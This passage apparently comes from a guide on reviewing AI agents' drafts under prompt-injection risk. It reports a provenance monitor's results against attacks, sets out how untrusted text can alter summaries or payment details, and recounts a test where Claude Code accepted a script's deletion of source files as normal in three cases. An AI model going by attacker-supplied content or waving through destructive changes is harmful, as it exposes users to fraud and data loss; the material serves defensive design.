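Software did better on the cases it could decide. The same researchers built a monitor that tracks which files an agent made from which sources and blocks violations. In 120 attacks on each of two small models, it cut unauthorised actions from 52 to 6 with the first and from 58 to 7 with the second. Each model also completed four fewer harmless tasks. The monitor's record of where files came from is the same kind of information a saved draft needs. When the researchers removed that record, unauthorised actions with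 the first model rose from 6 to 18.

### Five drafts

Suppose the labels are correct and the policy checks the arguments of a call as well as the decision to make it. The amount of review then depends mainly on what untrusted text can change in the draft:

| Draft | Review | What the person has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| A forwarded file | none, if the rules pass | nothing |
| A typed calendar entry | a targeted question | are these the right people and time? |
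| A payment | a targeted question | is this the right account and amount? |
| A summary | full review | is the text accurate and complete? |
| A code change | full review | does the code do what it should, and nothing else? |

**A forwarded file** can be sent without Ana's review if she named both the file and the recipient, and the recipient is permitted to read it. No model rewrites the content, so an attacker can't change it on the way. If the recipient isn't permitted to read the file, the software should ask her only about that. If the agent took the file's name from someone's notes, as in the Bob task, Ana should confirm the name too.

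**A typed calendar entry** has a few fields that Ana can check at a glance. The approval question should name the participants, because an invitation sends data to them, and show which fields came from outside. The agent could add an entry with no participants to her own calendar without asking, since she can delete it. But if the entry has a free-text description, she has to review that as she would a summary.

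**A payment** also has few fields, but a mistake is expensive and often permanent. The software should compare the account with saved ones and state any difference, such as "This account number came from a new sender and doesn't match the supplier's saved account." Ana should then check the number by some route other than the email. A company that relies on such approvals should test them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if approval is a formality, the agent has more autonomy than its settings suggest. It recommends recording how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal, and giving them some proposals with deliberate mistakes, which the software stops before they take effect.

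**A summary** needs full review if someone else will act on it, because an attacker could have changed any sentence or caused something to be left out. Ana has to compare it with the emails, which takes much of the time the summary was meant to save. For a routine update, she might reasonably check only the dates and amounts and accept the risk in the rest. Separate summaries of each email, listed by sender, would make the comparison quicker.

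**A code change** needs full review even when every source is trusted, because code can do harm that its author never intended. Tests and automatic checks can narrow what the reviewer has to look for. In one test of YoloFS, Claude Code ran 11 routine commands with hidden destructive effects. Once it could see which files had changed, it undid the damage in eight cases. In the other three, one of which was a deployment script that deleted the project's source folder, it decided the changes were a normal part of the job. YoloFS had kept those changes separate from the real files, so a user who reviewed them could still have rejected them.
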